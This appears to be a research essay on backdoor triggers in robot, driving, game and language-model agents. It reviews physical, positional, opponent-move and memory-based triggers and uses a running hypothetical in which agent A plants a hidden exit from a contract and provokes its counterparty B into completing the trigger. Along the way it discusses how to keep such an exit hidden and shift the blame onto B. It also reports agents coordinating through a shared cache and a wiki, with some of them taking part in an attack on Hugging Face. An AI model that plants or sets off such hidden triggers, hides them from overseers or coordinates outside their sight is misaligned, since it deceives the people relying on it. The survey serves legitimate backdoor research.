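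The agent can choose where to put its basketball, so it can use the best distance and angle. But a policy that recognises basketballs from many sides will also recognise one that a stranger happens to leave on the table. A key that tolerates wrong bits has the same trade-off, since it works more reliably but is easier to match by accident.

### Objects that mislead a robot

Many robots now run on *vision-language-action models*, which take camera images and an instruction in ordinary words and produce motor commands. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes GoBA, a method that trains the robot to pursue a different goal when a common object chosen as a trigger is in view. In a simulated example from *TMT* (2026), the robot is told to put a can of alphabet soup and some tomato sauce into a basket, but it picks up and carries an object called the "toxic box" instead. Its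 movements remain coherent throughout, so it does not look broken.

*AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared several attacks on three such models. In simulation, a red mug in the scene made the robots fail their tasks about 98 percent of the time. Making them carry out one specific other task from start to finish was much harder. An object alone worked in 46 percent of trials on average, and a typed word alone in 67 percent. If B left the typed channel open, A would probably do better to use it.

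The attacks succeeded less often on a real robot arm. A blue cube meant to make the arm open its gripper and drop its load worked in only 20 percent of trials. In simulation, the same type of attack on the same model had worked 94 percent of the time, with a red dot as the trigger. The attack that substitutes a different task succeeded in half of the real trials, but it needed both the cube and a typed word. The model with this backdoor completed its normal task only 60 percent of the time.

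*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) had more success on a real arm with an object alone. The trigger was an extra blue cup, and the planted behaviour was to put that cup on a white plate instead of doing the instructed task. The arm did this in 46 of 80 trials and did neither task in another 26, so it failed the instructed task in 72. This suggests that it is easier to plant a failure to do the task than a specific different action. The 72 is the more relevant number for A, because A only needs the arm not to pack the order.

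But the arm also failed 32 of 80 trials when the cup was absent. Much of this research counts every failed task as a successful attack, and as Li and colleagues point out in *AttackVLA*, this makes it hard to tell the effect of a backdoor from a model's ordinary mistakes. The blue cup still had a strong effect. It raised the failure rate from 40 to 90 percent, which means it spoiled about five-sixths of the tasks the arm would otherwise have completed.

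In *TrustVLA* (2026), a visible trigger still worked when its appearance, size or position changed. On a physical arm with two cameras, a backdoored policy completed a task with blocks unless a purple block was present. *FlipVLA* (2026) has the harder aim of making a policy fail when one particular irrelevant object is present, but not when others are. Defences designed for digital triggers have mostly worked poorly against physical ones, although the method in *TrustVLA*, which checks the camera images while the robot is running, removed most of the effect of visible triggers.

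### The state of an object

An object that only has to be present is a crude trigger, because anyone can leave a cup on a table. *FlowHijack* (An, Luo and colleagues, 2026) instead used an upside-down cup. In one version of the attack, the planted behaviour was a small error at the start of each movement, so the arm moved normally but missed its target. In simulation, 64 to 100 percent of tasks failed when the upside-down cup was in view, depending on the group of tasks. Without the cup, the success rate stayed within three percentage points of the clean model's.

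An and colleagues then varied the cup in a group of tasks where the attack always worked. An inverted cup still caused failure at least 95 percent of the time when it was half or double the normal size, or in a different place. When the cup was upright or on its side, only about 10 percent of tasks failed. The backdoored models in this group failed 2 to 6 percent of tasks with no cup trigger, so a cup that wasn't inverted may have caused a few failures, but the policy had clearly learned to distinguish it from an inverted one.

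The researchers also tried such triggers on a real robot arm, in a mock kitchen and at a desk. With a lid on a cup as the trigger, the gripper closed just short of the bowl it was supposed to pick up. In another case, a white bag in the background made the arm miss an ink bottle. These individual cases show that the effect can carry over to a real room, but not how often it does.

An overturned cup is a more useful trigger for A than a basketball because a robot arm could turn the cup over by itself. But A would need an excuse for doing so, and B's cameras would record it. A would need no excuse to put a lid on a cup, but lidded cups are so common in a working kitchen that they would keep triggering the exit.

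### The position of the robot's own arm

Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *State Backdoor*, put nothing in the scene at all. Their trigger is the position in which the robot arm starts. The arm has six joints, and the policy takes their starting angles as an input, together with the instruction $\ell$ and the current camera images $I_t$:

$$
a_t = \pi(\ell, s_0, I_t), \qquad s_0 = (\theta_1, \theta_2, \dots, \theta_6)
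$$

The planted behaviour is to fail the task when the arm starts from one particular combination of angles, only slightly different from the usual one. The arm then misses the bin or barely moves the ball.

Guo and colleagues tested five models on a cheap real robot arm with five tasks: putting a block in a bin, opening a drawer, pressing a button, inserting a peg and pushing a tennis ball. They ran 100 trials for each task. With the trigger, the arm failed between 89.5 and 98.3 percent of the time, and more than 90 percent of the time in 24 of the 25 combinations of model and task. Without the trigger, the success rate was less than four percentage points below that of clean models. Two earlier methods with visible triggers made the arm fail only 36 to 76 percent of the time on the same tasks.

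In simulation, the visible triggers did about as well as the starting position. Guo and colleagues conclude that changes in lighting, viewpoint and background weaken visible triggers in real rooms. These changes don't affect a joint angle. The starting position also had some weak results in simulation. On the longest tasks, two of the five models failed less often with the trigger (46 and 43 percent) than without it (52 and 54 percent), so the trigger apparently had no effect in those cases.

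In another test, Guo and colleagues presented models with several candidate positions, only one of which was the trigger. The models responded most strongly to the correct position 97 percent of the time. The researchers suggest that the owner of a dataset could plant such a trigger as a watermark, to prove later that someone had trained a model on the data.

This comes closer to self-activation than any trigger made of objects, because the agent sets its own body's position. Other traders also move a price, and someone has to bring a cup into the room, but an arm changes its own joint angles whenever it works. Unless someone resets the arm between jobs, it starts each order in the position where it finished the last one. A could end Monday's job with the arm a few degrees away from its usual resting place, and Tuesday's order would fail. The movement needs no extra resources or outside help,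 and B's cameras would show only an arm at rest.

Guo and colleagues, however, assume that a maintenance technician sets the position while calibrating the arm. Their experiment shows that the position works as a trigger, but not whether a robot would move into it to trigger its own hidden behaviour. For that, information about the position has to be available to someone or something on A's side, such as the technician, the software that parks the arm or, less plausibly, the policy itself.

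*When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) adds words to the instruction to turn the position's effect on or off. In its demonstration, a physical arm acts out the intended behaviour without running a backdoored model, so the evidence from real arms still comes from Guo and colleagues.

*StepTrigger* (Zhang, Obidov and Yang, 2026) uses another signal from the robot's body as the trigger, the pressure on its feet. In the simulation, a four-legged robot explores a room that contains a green ball, its normal target, and a blue cylinder that stands in for a person. After the robot walks over a dense patch of small stones, its planner starts choosing routes towards the cylinder. Someone has to lay the stones, but a robot that plans its own route could then decide whether to walk over them.

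Foot pressure is a noisy signal because walls, collisions and unsteady steps also disturb it. In tests on prepared examples, the planner switched its target in 76 percent of cases where the robot had crossed the stones. It ignored 92.5 percent of the other disturbances and behaved normally in 98.75 percent of undisturbed cases.

### An exit that fires only when A wants it to

A trigger that often fails is not a serious problem for A, because A can try again. Even the blue cube, which worked in 20 percent of trials, would have an 89 percent chance of working at least once in ten independent attempts. Real attempts are not fully independent, since a policy that fails to detect the cube in poor light will probably fail again a minute later, but A can move the cube or wait for better light.

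False firings matter much more, at least if the exit ends the contract for good, as it does in the commodity example. Suppose that something similar to the trigger turns up once a day for 100 days, and that A accepts a 1 percent risk of an accident over the whole period. If $q$ is the probability that the policy responds to a look-alike, A needs

$$
1 - (1-q)^{100} \le 0.01, \qquad \text{so} \quad q \le \text{about } 0.0001
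$$

The planner in *StepTrigger* responded to 7.5 percent of false cases. At that rate, A's contract would last about two weeks on average. With the bandana trigger, it would often end the first day someone came in wearing a hat.

Experiments with 80 to 200 trials are also far too small to establish a rate as low as one in 10,000. If a policy ignores a look-alike in all 100 trials, the true rate of false firing could still be as high as 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. To establish a rate of one in 10,000, A would need about 30,000 trials with no false firings. It could run that many in simulation, but the results on real arms show that simulated rates can be far from real ones.

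A could reduce the damage by choosing an exit that lasts for only one job. The starting position works this way, because the arm can do the next order normally if it starts from its usual place. An accident then causes one missed order, which A can pass off as a normal mistake, since the backdoored arms in *State Backdoor* failed 3 to 21 percent of real tasks without any trigger. But A has to set the trigger again for every order it wants to miss, and each repetition gives B another failure to compare with the arm's records.

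Another advantage of the starting position is that nobody else is likely to produce it by accident. Its natural firing rate depends almost entirely on where A's own arm usually comes to rest, which A can check before it plants the exit. But this control weakens A's excuse. A price can follow a pattern without any help from A, while A's own software or staff decide where its arm stops. Once B knows which position causes the failures, A can hardly blame the market or a passer-by, and would have to argue that it didn't know what the position did.

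## Do another agent's moves work as triggers?

A has a better excuse if somebody else makes the move that completes the trigger. The resting position of a robot arm can be traced directly to A, whereas a trader's bid or a customer's order comes from someone with their own reasons. Researchers have trained policies to react to other agents' moves, mostly in traffic simulations and games, but in these experiments the party that sets off the backdoor is an adversary of the model's user. The experiments show what a policy can learn to recognise, and from this we infer that a committer could use the same technique to escape its own promise.

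### A driver who slows down slightly

On a crowded ring road, small differences in speed grow into stop-and-go waves. *Stop-and-Go* (Wang, Sarkar and colleagues, 2020) simulates a 230-metre ring with 21 vehicles, where a single automated car can smooth out these waves. The car's controller, a network trained by trial and error, observes the car's own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. It needs about 50 seconds to get the traffic flowing evenly.

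The researchers then retrained the controller on driving data with about one trigger sample for every hundred ordinary ones. The trigger is a small region of speeds and gaps that a human driver ahead can produce by slowing down. In one run, the automated car was travelling at 3.99 m/s when the car ahead, 13.45 m away, slowed to 3.64 m/s, a difference of little more than 1 km/h. The original controller changes speed at only 0.18 m/s² in this state, but the backdoored one braked at 2.1 m/s². Five seconds later, a second trigger state made it accelerate again. Within about 25 seconds of the first trigger, the waves were back and some cars came to a complete stop.

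When nobody produced the trigger, the backdoored controller earned at most 1 percent less reward than the original. Wang and colleagues chose trigger states well inside the range of normal driving. The centre of the trigger region scored 15.5 on a measure of distance from the average that accounts for the spread of the data, and 99 percent of ordinary samples scored below 27. Two standard detection methods could not separate the trigger samples from the ordinary ones.

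But a state that looks so normal may also occur by accident, and the tests without a trigger covered only a few minutes of simulated time. Setting off the behaviour by accident hardly matters to someone who wants to cause traffic jams, but A would probably want a rarer trigger made of several moves in a row.

### An opponent who stands still

*BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021) studied contests between two simulated players. The attacker can only act as the other player's opponent and can't edit what that player observes. The attacker triggers the hidden behaviour by standing still for a short time.

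The backdoored player combines two policies. One plays to win, and the other tries to lose quickly. To train the losing policy, the researchers reversed the game's reward $R_t$ and added a fixed penalty $c < 0$ for every step that the game continued:

$$
\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E} \sum_{t} \gamma^t \,(c - R_t)
$$

Here $\gamma$ is a number up to 1 that can give later steps less weight. The resulting player lost in 12 to 51 percent fewer steps than one that did nothing.

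The researchers used a short program that switches between the two policies, but only to generate training data, since a visible switch would reveal the backdoor. They recorded the program's games, some with the trigger and some without, and trained a single network to copy its moves. They left out the program's own note of whether the trigger had occurred, so the network had to learn to detect the trigger from its observations of the field.

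The network also needs a memory, because the opponent resumes normal play after standing still and the game state may then show no sign of the pause. A policy that reacted only to the current state would go back to playing well. The researchers used an LSTM, a type of network that carries information forward from one step to the next. Its memory fades and lasts for hundreds of steps at most, so the losing policy has to lose quickly.

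They tested four games. Two were versions of Run to Goal, in which two players race to opposite finish lines. One version used four-legged "ants" and the other used humanoid figures. In You Shall Not Pass, one player tries to stop the other from reaching a line. Sumo is a wrestling match. The table gives the backdoored player's results, and the remaining matches were ties.

| Game | Wins without trigger | Wins with trigger | Losses without trigger | Losses with trigger |
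|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (ants) | 49.9% | 23.8% | 45.0% | 73.8% |
| Run to Goal (humanoids) | 47.1% | 9.9% | 52.2% | 20.8% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 49.9% | 17.0% | 50.1% | 83.0% |
| Sumo | 28.1% | 10.9% | 29.7% | 34.4% |

The win rate fell by 17 to 37 percentage points. The pause is unlikely to have caused this directly, since an opponent who stands still should be easier to beat. In the humanoid race, however, the trigger also reduced the number of losses, because 69 percent of the matches ended in a tie. The network had learned to stop winning without always losing, which would be enough for A, whose policy only has to stop delivering.

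The limited memory is a bigger problem for A. A policy that reads the price once a day could remember a trigger for the rest of a 100-day contract. One that reads it every minute would forget within hours and start delivering again, unless it found a trace of the event in its own records.

Any opponent might also stand still for a moment. A longer pause is less likely to happen by accident, and it worked better as a trigger. In the race between ants, the backdoored player still won 41 percent of matches after a pause of five steps, but only 5 percent after a pause of 100. The researchers add that a long pause is easier for an observer to notice.

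### A response learned through legal play

In both of these experiments, the attacker controls the victim's training. *Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) showed that this control isn't necessary. Developers often download ready-made agents for their own agents to practise against, and in this attack the attacker supplies only one of these opponents. The opponent makes only legal moves and has no access to the victim's observations, rewards or weights.

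The opponent usually plays to win. Occasionally it makes the trigger move, doing nothing for four steps, and then checks whether the victim gives the planted response, which in Pong is also doing nothing for four steps. The opponent works out the victim's moves from changes on the screen, using a small separate network that is right more than 99.5 percent of the time. If the victim gives the planted response, the opponent starts to lose on purpose. In Pong it avoids the ball, in Boxing it moves its head into the victim's fist, and in Surround it steers into the nearest wall. Once it has given away a set amount of reward, it plays to win again.

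The victim learns the response because it pays. Many learning algorithms estimate the future reward that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$:

$$
Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k+1} \;\middle|\; s_t = s,\; a_t = a\right]
$$

Doing nothing is normally a poor move in these games, but just after the trigger it leads to a series of easy points, so its estimated value rises in those states. The points are genuine, and nobody has altered the victim's data.

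Liu and colleagues report that 3 percent of the training data was affected, meaning that the opponent had a 3 percent chance of starting the trigger at each step of normal play. The highest response rate was in Boxing, where a victim with an LSTM gave the planted response to 91.3 percent of triggers. In Pong, the rate was 31 to 48 percent. Networks with an LSTM learned the response better than networks without one in every game. In the best Boxing case, the victim's average score fell from 82.6 to 13.1 when the opponent spent 30 percent of its time on trigger moves, but only to 67.9 when it spent 10 percent.

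Some sequences were much easier to teach than others. In Pong, three moves up in a row triggered the planted response 65 percent of the time, but up, up, down triggered it only 14.5 percent of the time. This is a problem for A, because a good key has to come from a large set of irregular patterns. Pong also has only three effective moves, so a sequence of three carries less than 5 bits.

Accidental responses were rare by the standards of a game. In Surround, a victim facing a normal opponent did nothing for four steps 0.7 percent of the time. But if A's policy acted once a day and its exit fired at that rate, the contract would have only about an even chance of lasting 100 days. Lengthening the planted response to eight steps cut the rate to 0.09 percent, which would still mean a 9 percent risk of an accidental exit over the same period.

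If A's owner planted an exit in this way, B could inspect all the training records and find only legal games with correct scores. Whoever supplied the practice opponent could also have planted the exit without the owner's knowledge.

### Why ordinary moves are hard to single out

Short pauses and small changes of speed occur in the environment anyway, so they are in-distribution triggers. Ashcraft and Karra introduced the term and built two examples.

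The first example is a small grid world in which an agent has to reach a green square without stepping into lava. The grid has a river of lava running across it and a separate line of three lava squares. The trigger is a cross or T formed where the line meets the river. The agent reached the green square in 97 of 100 tests without this pattern, and walked into the lava pattern in 94 of 100 tests with it.

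In the second example, Pursuit, four pursuers work together to surround an evader. Ashcraft and Karra retrained one pursuer so that when it sees it is one step away from completing the circle, it keeps returning to that position without closing in. No single agent creates this trigger, because the evader and the other pursuers must also be in the right places. The trigger would make a bad exit, because the pursuers reach this position whenever they are about to succeed.

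Ashcraft and Karra suggest that in-distribution triggers are harder to detect because detection methods usually look for anomalies. A greyed-out corner never appears in an untampered recording of a game, so a single one is suspicious. The lava squares, by contrast, appear in every game, and only their arrangement matters. When the trigger is a series of moves, it may not be present at any single moment. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) distinguishes instant triggers from sequential ones, such as a particular run of actions over four steps. Chen and colleagues point out that to detect a sequential trigger, a defender has to recognise a subtle pattern across several steps.

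The victim's own behaviour can be part of the pattern too. In *PolicyGuard* (2026), the state that triggers this kind of backdoor depends on the states and actions of both agents, so the same opponent move may have an effect in one situation and not in another. If each of two agents has five possible moves, there are 25 combinations at each step and about 390,000 over four steps, equivalent to a key of nearly 19 bits. A defender also doesn't know how many steps the pattern has. Both papers propose defences that work while the agent is running, but *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which summarises a US government research programme, still describes detecting and removing backdoors as difficult.

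In *BLAST*, Fang, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested longer patterns in the strategy game StarCraft, with a team of three to eight units fighting an enemy team. Only one unit on the team has the backdoor. The trigger is an enemy unit moving for four or five steps while staying at particular distances from the backdoored unit. The backdoored unit then leaves the main battle and wanders within sight of its teammates, which draws some of them into bad positions.

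Fang and colleagues tried nine combinations of map and learning algorithm. The team won 91 to 96 percent of its games without the trigger and between 0 and 18 percent with it. The high win rate without the trigger suggests that enemy units rarely made the walk by accident, although the researchers did not count how often this happened. They also spread the planted behaviour over 20 or 40 steps after the trigger to make the connection harder to see. Two common detection methods failed to separate 950 triggered samples from 28,000 clean ones.

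A trigger that is too ordinary also causes trouble during training. In *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors*, Messaoud, Grosse and colleagues (2023) trained a model that helps self-driving cars predict where nearby vehicles will go. They altered the training data, which was recorded traffic from Boston and Singapore, so that when one car behaved in a certain way, the model would falsely predict that another car would brake or turn.

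Triggers that consisted only of a position, such as a car 25 metres ahead, were hard for the model to learn. The recordings probably contained many ordinary drivers in the same position, which the model could not tell from the trigger. On the road, such drivers could also set off the backdoor by accident. A rare sequence of slowing down, speeding up and slowing down again worked better than plain braking. Braking also worked well when the researchers combined it with a position, even if the braking car was behind the one whose path the model was predicting. A car behind should have little influence on the driver in front, so an investigator might not think to look there.

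### Accomplices, strangers and provocation

None of these experiments tests an agent that gets others to set off its backdoor, so what follows is inference. A's owner runs the policy, so the owner can rehearse the trigger as often as they like.

A could use an accomplice. Liu and colleagues point out that any opponent who knows about the backdoor can exploit it. In the running example, A could ask a friendly trading firm to sell on two particular days and buy on two others, while A trades as usual. But the firm would then know the pattern, and could sell it to B or use it to blackmail A.

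A could reduce this risk by asking one firm to sell and another to buy, so that neither knows the whole pattern. Liu and colleagues describe triggers that several attackers produce together, but their tests with more than two players used only one attacker. Messaoud and colleagues provide better evidence. Their model easily learned a trigger in which two cars perform the same manoeuvre at the same time, but they did not pursue it because an attacker would have to control and coordinate both cars in traffic.

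An unwitting third party, such as a fund whose trading program responds to A's orders, has no secret to reveal. The fund could truthfully tell an investigator that it had traded for its own reasons and had never heard of A's contract. If the program reacts as expected 80 percent of the time, A gets four reactions in a row on 41 percent of attempts and has a 79 percent chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. But A has less control over a stranger than over an accomplice, and the fund might complete the pattern in a month when A wants to keep the contract.

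B may be the easiest party to predict, since A deals with it every day. Suppose the contract allows A to deliver at any time before the evening, but A normally delivers in the morning, and B's factory needs the commodity by noon. The exit still requires four daily closes that go down, up, down and up by nearly the same small amount.

A waits for a day when the price happens to fall by about the right amount. The next day, A delivers in the evening. B can't wait that long, so it buys a day's supply on the spot market, and the price rises. On the third day, A delivers in the morning again. B now has an extra day's supply and sells it, and the price falls. On the fourth day, A is late again, B buys again, and the price rises. This completes the pattern, and A's policy makes it stop delivering for good. The three price moves B caused are similar in size because B traded the same quantity each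 time. This would work only in a market thin enough for B's orders to outweigh everyone else's.

Up to this point, A has kept to the contract and made no unusual trades. If B investigates who moved the price, it will find that its own orders caused three of the four moves. Those orders were pivotal, since the pattern would not have appeared without them. A's late deliveries were also pivotal, because B would not have placed the orders without them, but they are one step further back in the chain of causes and have an everyday explanation, such as a delayed lorry. A could even complain that B's erratic trading had disrupted the market and confused a policy trained on calmer prices.

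A second attack in *Stop-and-Go* shows how a provoked reaction can shift the blame. The driver ahead slows to about 2 m/s when the automated car is about 2 metres behind and travelling at 4 m/s. The original controller brakes hard in this situation, but the backdoored one accelerated and hit the car in front within a second. The attack succeeded in all 20 simulations with different starting conditions. The attacker aims to claim on the insurance, because in many countries the law holds the car behind at fault. The blame in this attack falls on the user of the backdoored policy, whereas in the running example it would fall on B. In both cases, the party that set up the situation did something that looks harmless by itself.

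Provocation is easier for B to trace than the other methods. B may not know why a stranger traded, but it knows why it placed its own orders, and its records will show that each purchase followed a late delivery. B could also unknowingly spoil the plan by keeping a few days' stock in reserve.

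## Have AI agents prepared the conditions for their own later behaviour?

In the scheme with the late deliveries, somebody on A's side has to think of delivering late. For an AI agent to carry out such a scheme alone, it must have a behaviour that depends on a condition, know the condition or at least act as if it did, and change the world so that the condition holds. The behaviour must then follow.

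The experiments with objects, positions and other agents' moves cover only the beginning and end of this sequence, because someone other than the agent set up the trigger. This was true even when the trigger was the starting position of the robot's own arm. Evidence on whether an agent can know its trigger, and whether it would act to bring it about, comes from several lines of research, some of them unrelated to backdoors.

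If A's owner planted the exit, the owner already knows the pattern and can trade on it. An agent that planted the exit unaided would be a bigger problem for B, because there would be no instruction from the owner to the trading desk for an investigator to find.

### Agents whose own actions lead to the next trigger

Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Trigger*, planted a backdoor with several triggers, where each planted action leads the agent to the next trigger. They used WebShop, a simulated online shop where an agent finds and buys the product a user wants. The planted behaviour was to buy the most expensive item instead.

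The researchers first explored the shop to find a path to that item, and picked out distinctive text on the pages along the way. They then trained the agent to take the $k$-th planted action at step $t$ only if

$$
\tau_k \text{ appears in } o_t \quad \text{and} \quad n_t = k - 1
$$

Here $o_t$ is what the agent observes at step $t$, $\tau_k$ is the $k$-th trigger, and $n_t$ is the number of triggers the agent has already met and acted on in the right order. The first trigger is a rare string in the user's request. The later ones are on the shop's pages, which the agent reaches through its own clicks.

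Four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters took the planted actions in 97 to 100 percent of cases, averaged over three steps. When part of the chain was missing, they took them in at most 4 percent of cases. Most of them then returned to the user's task, although Llama 3.1 did so only 57 percent of the time with one incomplete combination. For a model that also reads images, the paper gives two success rates for the last step, 100 and 75 percent.

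The planted examples improved one model's score on normal shopping tasks, which was 0.38 before any of this training, 0.56 after training on clean examples alone, and 0.68 with the backdoor. Qiu and colleagues think the examples of broken chains trained it to handle unexpected pages. Two models with no earlier training in shopping did worse with the backdoor than with clean examples alone. Still, B might choose a policy with a hidden exit because it performed well in testing.

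The agent's actions bring about each later trigger, but a click changes only what the agent sees, not the shop itself. The agent also doesn't need to know what the next trigger is, because the researchers found the path and trained every action along it. The chain also starts with a typed key, which B could block.

### An agent's memory as part of the trigger

Many agents keep notes between tasks, and the surrounding software adds these notes to the model's input when the next task begins. Like A's stock level, the notes are a state that the agent sets and later observes, but they can hold far more than 40 bits.

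Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Agent Backdoors*, used such notes to spread an attack over several sessions, each of which started with a fresh conversation. In their main example, the agent has to copy information from a file and send it over a network, but file access and network access are never available in the same session. After a typed trigger in the first session, the agent writes down that it is waiting to collect the information. When it gets file access, it saves the information in its notes and records that it is now waiting to send it. It sends the information in a later session with network access. The researchers represent this as a Mealy machine, a simple model of a device with a limited number of stages:

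$$
(m, \sigma) \mapsto (\delta(m,\sigma), \lambda(m,\sigma))
$$

The agent's notes record the current stage, $m$, and the agent finds $\sigma$ in the current session. Together, $m$ and $\sigma$ determine the next stage, $\delta$, and the agent's action, $\lambda$. Because the agent writes the next stage into its notes, it supplies one of the two parts of its next trigger.

Four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters completed the whole programme correctly in 71.7 to 94.7 percent of runs. In OpenClaw, a publicly available agent program, both models tested succeeded 85 percent of the time.

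Another version is closer to an exit from a contract. The agent waits for news of negative earnings, negative cash flow and a halt in supplies, in any order. It notes each one when it reads about it and sends off a report once it has seen all three. This worked in 97 to 100 percent of runs. B would find such an exit hard to spot because the three pieces of news need not appear on the same day.

B could ask for a policy without a memory, but this might not be enough. In *Stateless Yet Not Forgetful* (Salem, Paverd and Abdelnabi, 2026), a model hides its progress in the wording of its own replies and recovers it when those replies come back as input. Dai and colleagues adapted the three-part condition from this paper.

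Accidents could still spoil such an exit for A. Without the typed trigger, agents in the researchers' own test environment attempted the main programme's final action in at most 0.7 percent of runs, but one model in OpenClaw did so in 4 percent. Each run lasted five sessions, so a 100-day contract with one session a day would equal 20 runs. At 4 percent per run, the contract would have about a 56 percent chance of ending by accident.

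Dai and colleagues also removed the training examples for one step of the programme at a time. The agents then failed at that step every time, while the other steps mostly still worked. This suggests that the agents had learned separate reflexes, since an agent that understood the purpose of the programme might sometimes have worked out the missing step. The agents also waited for network access without trying to obtain it.

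In Zou, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *EvolvAttack*, nobody trains the agent to keep special notes. The agent operates apps by looking at screenshots, and the software around it stores its past actions and shows it the relevant ones later. The trigger has two parts, a small coloured patch on the screen and a memory that already contains the planted action:

| | Memory without the planted action | Memory with the planted action |
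|---|---|---|
| No patch | Normal behaviour | Normal behaviour |
| Patch | Normal behaviour, with rare exceptions | Planted action |

The process starts on the rare occasions when the agent takes the planted action and the software stores it. The next time the patch appears, the agent may see the stored action and is then more likely to repeat it, which adds another copy to its memory. The agent responded to the patch with the planted action 0.5 percent of the time at the start and more than 95 percent within 100 interactions. Zou and colleagues tested three models and four agent programs, and the models' weights did not change.

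For B, this means a test of the frozen policy could show almost nothing even with the correct trigger, and the daily check that A is still running the same file would keep passing. To find the backdoor, a tester would have to replay a long history that includes the patch and let the agent build up its memory. But somebody else still has to supply the patch, and the agent doesn't fill its memory in order to activate anything.

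The trigger in *MetaBackdoor* (2026) is the length of the text the model is processing. An ordinary conversation can reach this length without anyone typing anything unusual, which the paper calls self-activation. In one test, the activation rate rose to 37 percent when the text was 500 to 700 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). Length would be a poor trigger, because any long conversation could set it off. An agent could presumably reach the trigger sooner by writing longer replies, but the test did not measure this.

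### Learners that change their own future inputs

An agent can also come to influence its own future situation when nobody has planted anything. Krueger and colleagues demonstrated this in 2020 with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the agent plays against its own previous move. It earns the following points in each round:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
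| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round, but cooperating raises the next round's reward by more than that. An agent that always defects therefore gets −1/2 per round, while one that always cooperates gets 0. The researchers set the learning algorithm to consider only the current round, which should have made the agents defect every time.

With ordinary training, they almost always did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A learner that had been cooperating was in a better position when the comparison came, so the procedure tended to copy it. Many of the populations learned to cooperate, especially large ones with frequent comparisons. Even without this selection, an agent trained with a simple method called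 Q-learning cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time in three of five runs. Because the agent usually repeated its last move, it was often cooperating when it benefited from earlier cooperation, which raised its estimate of the value of cooperating.

Krueger and colleagues largely removed the effect by moving the learners between copies of the game after each round, so that each learner's investment benefited a different learner. Cooperation then fell nearly to its level in ordinary training, although it remained as high as 20 percent in small populations with very frequent comparisons.

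This remedy did not work well in their simulation of a news service. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests and the mix of readers faster. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60 percent accurate, so a learner may need to be fairly good at its task before it exploits its influence.

Something similar could happen to A's policy before the contract is signed. Suppose A's owner tests several versions in a simulated market and keeps the ones that earn the most over a whole contract. When the spot price is high, the exit raises A's earnings, so a version whose trades happen to complete the pattern would earn more. After many rounds of selection, the policy might tend to complete the pattern and trigger its own exit, without containing anything like a plan to do so.

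This is speculative, because Krueger and colleagues planted no backdoor and gave their learners an easy way to influence what came next. A rare trigger would give selection far fewer cases to act on. If the pattern has a 1 percent chance of appearing during a contract, the chance that at least one of 20 versions will meet it in one round of separate rehearsals is only about 18 percent.

### Marks in a shared store

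In 2026, AI agents also changed what other agents did later by leaving information in places they shared. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, a small experiment with four agents per run. Two of the agents each held half of the information needed for a calculation. For example, each had to add up the digits of its own number and multiply the sum by its partner's sum, but neither could see the other's number. All four agents could save and read entries in a shared store, but the instructions described it as each agent's own workspace and didn't mention other agents.

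The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, mostly in 50 runs each. With GPT-6 Astra, at least one agent read another agent's entry in every run, and both partners submitted the correct answer in 48 of 50. With Claude Sonnet 5, an agent read another's entry in only 2 of 50 runs, and with two of the three Gemini models, no agent ever did. The models differed mainly in whether their agents saved their half of the calculation at all. In 493 of the 501 runs where a list of entries included one written by another agent, an agent went on to read another's entry.

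In a follow-up, the researchers kept the instructions the same but secretly gave each agent a private store. GPT-6 Astra's joint successes fell from 49 of 50 runs to none. In a second researcher's independent rebuild of the experiment, they fell from 47 to none. Removing the words "check your workspace again before submitting" had almost as large an effect. The number of runs in which an agent read another's entry fell from 50 to 1 in both versions of the experiment. The agents still looked at the store at the start, when it was empty, but did not list its contents again after their partner had written to it.

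Agents have done the same thing outside controlled experiments. Abrahamsson and colleagues describe how, in July 2026, agents in OpenAI's evaluations turned a shared cache for software packages into a message board. Outside investigators counted about 1,200 agents on the board, about 700 of which took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

*The Mechanics of a Swarm* (Lütje, 2026) reconstructs an earlier case in which agents from an OpenAI evaluation wrote to a public wiki for German-speaking software developers between 24 May and 2 July. The wiki's archive contains 14,591 revisions from this period, which Lütje estimates came from about 876 separate runs of the evaluation. The agents settled on common formats for their posts within a day. Some runs were hours ahead of others on the same questions, so their posts could have given later runs the answers. But Lütje found no robust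 link between coordination and progress in the 510 groups of agents whose progress left a trace. The archive also has no control condition, so it cannot establish what caused the agents to coordinate.

These agents changed their surroundings in ways that affected later behaviour, without being asked, but nobody had planted a response to the marks they left. A partner's half of a calculation is useful to any agent that needs it, whereas A's price pattern would be of no use to a policy without the exit. Abrahamsson and colleagues also did not measure whether the agents wrote their entries for others to read. In the one run they describe step by step, the two agents with no partner also saved their results, which looks like ordinary note-taking.

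### Can a model name its own trigger?

A policy can react to a trigger without being able to identify it. Training teaches the policy to respond when the trigger appears, but language models often fail to reverse the associations they learn. For example, a model that has learned to behave a certain way when it sees a particular word may be unable to say which word causes that behaviour.

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, asked backdoored models to guess their own triggers. They scored each guess $s'$ by how much it overlapped with the real trigger $s$:

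$$
\frac{|s' \cap s|}{|s' \cup s|}
$$

The score is 1 for an exact match and 0 if the two have nothing in common. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters scored 0. After extra training on reversed examples, where the model sees a response and has to produce the request that led to it, their best of 200 guesses still scored only 0.02 and 0.042 on average. Shen and colleagues note that this method worked better in earlier studies, which used larger models and simpler backdoors.

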